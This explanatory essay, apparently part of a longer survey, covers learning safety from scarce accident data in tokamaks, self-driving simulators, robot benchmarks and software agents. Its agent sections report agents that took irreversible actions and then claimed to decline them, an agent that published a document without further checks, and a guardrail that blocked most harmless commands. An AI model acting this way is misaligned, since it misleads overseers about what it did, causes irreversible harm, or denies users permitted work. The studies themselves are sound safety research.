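In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network without any disruptions from the new machine. The training data were 2,093 pulses from EAST, a Chinese tokamak with a plasma ring 1.85 metres in radius. They tested the network on 1,596 pulses from J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese machine with a radius of 1.05 metres, and 296 of those pulses ended in disruption. Because the plasma changes faster on J-TEXT, they counted only the last 25 milliseconds before a disruption as the warning period there, compared with the last 125 on EAST.

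The first version learned only from labelled EAST pulses. For the second, the researchers first trained the network on 18 million unlabelled EAST segments to match magnetic readings with X-ray and other readings from the same moment. For the last two, they added simulated disruptions. A physics program simulated J-TEXT plasmas after an injection of impurities, and another calculated what J-TEXT's sensors would have measured. The simulated signals were unrealistically clean, so for the final version the researchers also replaced the strength of each frequency in them with values from real EAST recordings.

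| Training data | Disruptions caught | Safe pulses with a false alarm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled EAST pulses | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| The same, after pretraining on unlabelled EAST data | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adjusted J-TEXT signals added | 69% | 45% | 57% |

On EAST itself, the pretrained network caught 91% of disruptions with 9% false alarms. On J-TEXT, as the first row shows, it recognized nearly every disruption but also flagged nearly everything else. We would expect this pattern if normal behaviour is what fails to transfer.

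Accuracy is a misleading measure here, though Liu and colleagues emphasize its rise from 50% to 57%. A predictor that never gave a warning would score 81%, because it would be right about all 1,300 safe pulses. A better measure is the gap between the share of disruptions caught and the share of safe pulses flagged, which is zero for a predictor that gives warnings at random. Pretraining widened this gap from 8 to 23 percentage points. The adjusted simulations widened it only to 24, so their main effect was to make the network give fewer warnings. Missed disruptions rose from about 62 to 92, while false alarms fell from about 728 to 585. This makes the predictor worse if one missed disruption does more harm than about five false alarms, as it surely would at ITER.

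Even if operators had averted every disruption they were warned about, 92 of the 1,596 pulses (5.8%) would still have disrupted. That rate is almost six times ITER's limit. The method may also need more from the new machine than its name suggests, because one step matches the statistics of the simulated signals to those of real signals from that machine. This seems to require some measurements from it, though not of disruptions. Liu and colleagues say they ran few simulations because each takes a lot of computation, and they plan to simulate more kinds of instability.

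### A learned model for shutting down a plasma

Wang and colleagues used a learned world model to plan safer pulses on TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. They concentrated on the rampdown, the phase in which operators reduce the current to end the pulse. A rampdown removes the energy that makes a disruption harmful, but it can also cause one. One limit concerns the plasma's density n relative to its current I, measured by the Greenwald fraction

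f = n × π × a² / I

where a is the plasma's minor radius, half the thickness of the ring. The plasma becomes unstable at around f = 1. If operators halve the current before the density has had time to fall, f doubles. But if they bring the current down slowly, the plasma stays energetic for longer.

Their model combines known physics with neural networks. For example, it predicts the stored energy W with an equation of the form

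change in W = heating from the current + external heating − radiation − W/τ

where τ measures how well the plasma holds its heat. Neural networks estimate the heating from the current and the radiation. A learned formula gives τ, and another network may correct it by at most 25% in either direction. With so much structure built in, the model could learn from 311 past rampdowns, only five of which came from the high-performance conditions of interest. It simulates about 10,000 rampdowns per second. A reinforcement-learning program used these simulations to find a plan that reduced the current and energy quickly while keeping four quantities, including f, within limits set by the researchers.

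The original rampdown had disrupted at a current of about 80,000 amperes and a stored energy of about 4 kilojoules. In the new plans, the researchers aimed for 40,000 amperes and half a kilojoule. An early one failed because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the planned value, which made the plasma's vertical instability grow about ten times as fast. The simulations used for planning hadn't included such errors. After the researchers added random gap errors to them, a later pulse stayed stable despite a similar error.

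Wang and colleagues then raised the starting current from 140,000 to 170,000 amperes, a high-performance condition for which they had no rampdown data. Both attempts brought the current below the target, although in one a heating beam failed and the plasma began with an instability that the model didn't include. This is an encouraging test of prediction beyond the data, but two successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. They also warn that the worst 5% of the model's predictions can be far off.

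The model predicts how fast the plasma approaches limits that physicists worked out from earlier disruptions, rather than predicting disruptions directly. A robot could similarly learn its braking distance in an aisle if someone told it where the edge was. TCV's operators could also tolerate the failure that revealed the effect of gap errors. ITER will start at low performance and increase it in small steps, and Wang and colleagues think their approach may suit such a campaign. If engineers retrain the model along the way, each prediction has to extend only slightly beyond the data, but JET's results show how much the risk can grow in one such step.

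### Generated hazards for self-driving cars

By February 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered nearly 200 million miles. The 3/n rule implies that a hazard that never occurred in those miles could still be common enough to turn up about three times in the next 200 million. Waymo (2026) hopes to prepare its cars for such hazards with the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 learned to generate interactive 3D scenes by training on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, the laser distance measurements its cars rely on.

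The resulting model can simulate scenes that Waymo's fleet has never recorded. Published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant on the road and a truck facing the wrong way. Engineers can describe a scene in words, place other road users in it, or change the car's path in a recorded drive. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place, so footage of other people's accidents could become training material.

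According to TTNews, Wayve also has a world model for generating synthetic data, while Nvidia and Uber plan to collect millions of hours of robotaxi driving. More hours of driving will add some rare events, but the drivers will still avoid most of the collisions that a model would need in its training data.

Waymo's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurements, so it provides no test of whether the generated events match what would happen in reality. None of the captions describes a crash involving Waymo's own car. A convincing image of a flooded street doesn't show that the model can predict when a car will lose its grip in the water. Ordinary videos don't record steering or braking, so the model probably learned the results of the car's actions mostly from driving data, in which accidents are rare.

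The driving models Vista and GEM have already been tested for this, and both failed to generate most of 100 real collisions. Waymo could run the same test on its own model by converting dashcam videos of crashes into simulations. The result would matter because Waymo wants to use the simulations as a safety benchmark. If a simulator rendered only 12% of collisions, as GEM did, a car that would really crash in 50 test scenes might appear to crash in only 6.

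### Turning injury reports into questions for robots

Household robots have few accident records of their own, but hospitals have many records of people hurt at home and elsewhere. Since 2001, the US National Electronic Injury Surveillance System has collected reports of around 500,000 injuries a year from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals. Each report includes a short description of what happened. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) used these reports to build part of ASIMOV, a test of whether a pretrained model can tell safe actions from dangerous ones.

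A program writes a situation based on an injury report and pairs it with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. Some questions are about what a bystander should do. To make the test harder, a language model adds a sentence that reverses the right answer. For instance, it may be safe for a robot to hand someone a pan, but not if the pan has just come out of the oven. A model that only associates pans with safety, or ovens with danger, will get one of the two versions wrong.

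The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, adds video. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes how language, image and video generators were used to turn injury reports into text and short films, and safety rules into pictures. One of the questions, listed in Google's report on its robot model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), is how severe the most likely injury would be after a robot carries out an action. This goes beyond asking whether the action is allowed, because the answer requires a prediction of the consequence and a judgment of how bad it is. The warehouse robot's delivery records contain no such predictions or judgments.

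Pretraining could therefore supply much of what a careful agent's own data lack. People have written a great deal about falls, burns and crushed fingers, so a language model can describe what happens when a heavy machine drives off a loading dock, even if it has no record of this particular dock. Safe deliveries can't distinguish between the two warehouse models, but such text is evidence for the one with the drop if this dock resembles the docks people have written about.

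ASIMOV's written questions already contain the relevant facts. A question can state that the floor is icy and the edge is three metres away, but a robot has to detect this with its sensors and estimate how far it will slide while it still has room to stop. A correct written answer doesn't show that it can do so. The video questions come closer to testing this, but another model generated the videos and may have depicted the injuries inaccurately. If so, a robot could pass the test by relying on cues that real accidents don't have.

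### Noticing an irreversible step in time

Software agents, which use language models to operate computers, show the difference between recognizing a hazard and acting on it. They can delete files, publish private data or spend money, and these actions often can't be undone. In mid-2025, the best language models were poor even at recognizing such actions. *WebGuard* (2025) tested how well they predicted the outcomes of actions on websites, and they caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk ones. The paper points out that even a detector that caught 95% would miss one in twenty.

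Newer models can do better with prompting. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) introduces a game in which an agent may read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the necessary change impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played perfectly in a version without this rule. With the rule, these models and the older GPT-4o mini read the wrong record in a quarter to three quarters of games, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

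The models had all the information they needed to avoid the mistake. Adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules prevented a third to a half of the fatal readings. Repeating it on every record prevented most of them, as did notes explaining what each record would lock. GPT-4o mini was the exception, and no reminder helped it. The other models could work out the consequence but didn't reliably do so unless something prompted them at the right moment. The game is artificial, and most real agents can read a file without changing anything, but it is useful because the danger is hidden in a step that normally does no harm, like driving at an ordinary speed onto ice.

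*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a more obvious failure of timing, in which some agents took an irreversible action and then announced that they were declining to take it. A test based only on the final answer would count this as caution.

### When predictions of risk don't lead to safer actions

A natural remedy is to have a world model check every action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven language models in this role. The models predicted which steps in recorded office tasks and simulated household tasks would break a safety rule, up to six steps ahead in the office tasks and three in the household ones.

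Many predictions looked accurate only because most steps were harmless. If 5 steps in 100 are risky, a model that never warns is right 95% of the time. The predictor on J-TEXT showed the same effect. Several models caught clearly fewer risks beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy barely changed. Some models didn't decline steadily, and a few improved again at later steps.

The researchers then let four of the models act with a world model that predicted risks. When the models could choose whether to consult it, two became slightly less safe on the office tasks. The agents changed their planned action after about nine in ten consultations, but corrected an unsafe action in at most a fifth of cases. When every action had to pass a check, all four became safer on the office tasks, by 3 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. On the household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely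 rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. The checks also made the models process about six times as much text on the office tasks and three times as much on the household tasks.

To test whether the agents used the content of the warnings, Zhao and colleagues kept the decision to block or allow each action but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text. The safety score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, rose by 3.5 points, while its task score fell by 10.5. The safety benefit therefore came from blocking actions, and the explanation mainly helped the agent find another way to finish. In another version, they reversed every risk judgment, so that the check stopped safe actions and let risky ones through. The task score fell from 82 to 14, and the safety score rose to 90 because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule.

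Knowing exactly what the next action would do wasn't enough to make the agent safe either. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what happened, Qwen's safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the world model's predictions (85.1). Each report covered only one action, and an agent can still reach a bad outcome through a series of acceptable steps. An agent may also stop checking after a favourable prediction. In one recorded case, the world model predicted no risk from publishing a document, and the agent published it without checking further.

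Predictions are also weak when the danger depends on local details. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing temporary files from a software project. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, someone has written the project's instructions so that it also deletes the source code and its history. General knowledge of software isn't enough to predict which of these the command will do in a given project.

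One study built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command did damage, and paired each with a harmless twin that had the same request and command. A language model had to approve or block each command. When it first predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When it instead saw the effects of a trial run on an isolated copy of the project, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 1.0% of the twins. Prediction therefore prevented harm in four more tasks than the trial run but wrongly blocked 62 more commands, so it prevented harm mostly by blocking indiscriminately.

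The trial run stages the failure just before it would happen. A computer can do this because it can copy the project, run the command with the network switched off and discard the result. A robot can't copy the dock, so it has to look at this particular edge to find out whether it is dangerous. Its general prediction that edges are dangerous is equivalent to a warning based on the command alone.

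### What accident records leave out

These records contain only accidents that happened and that somebody reported. Robot accidents are rare, and so are reports of them. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites a US count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, fewer than three a year, and a Finnish study that calls international data on robot accidents "scarce". The injury reports that ASIMOV draws on are far more numerous, but they mostly describe people hurting themselves without a robot, so they may include no close equivalent to a robot arm crushing a hand by closing too hard.

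The hospital system also counts only injuries that bring someone to an emergency department, so it misses cuts treated at home and the near-accidents that would be most useful for learning where danger begins. Records of equipment faults can fill part of that gap. *Robot Accident Investigation* also cites 10,624 reports on surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration collected between 2000 and 2013. Three quarters of them concerned malfunctions, which outnumbered reported injuries by almost six to one. The reports include 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million operations, or about one in 12,000. The robots may have caused more deaths than this if hospitals failed to report some, or fewer if some patients would have died anyway.

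Accident records also can't show how risky an action is, because they leave out the times it went well. Suppose people use stairs a billion times and suffer 50,000 injuries, while they use chainsaws a million times and suffer 500. The records then contain 100 times as many stair injuries, although each use of a chainsaw is ten times as dangerous. A robot trained only on the injuries would learn to be much more careful on stairs than with chainsaws. Logs of safe driving have the opposite fault, since they contain almost no crashes. Engineers need both kinds of record, and need to know how common each situation is.

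Changing the ratio of safe to dangerous examples in the training data changes what a predicted probability means. More than 99% of the segments in EAST's recordings are free of disruption, but Liu and colleagues trained their network on three safe segments for each dangerous one to give it enough dangerous examples. The odds of danger were therefore 1 to 3 in the training data, compared with at most 1 to 99 in the full recordings. Unless engineers correct for this difference, the network can overstate the odds of danger by a factor of 33 or more. That may be acceptable for an alarm, but it would distort the decisions of a planner that weighs the probability of an accident against the value of finishing a task.

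Correcting the records of past accidents cannot add a kind of accident that has never happened. Liu and colleagues expect ITER's plasma to disrupt in new ways, partly because the particles produced by fusion will heat it, which the records of older machines don't show. A predictor trained on those records has no examples of the warning signs of these new disruptions. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent would treat such a plasma as risky simply because it was new, but it would treat every other step toward higher performance as equally risky, including the steps that ITER's operators need to take.
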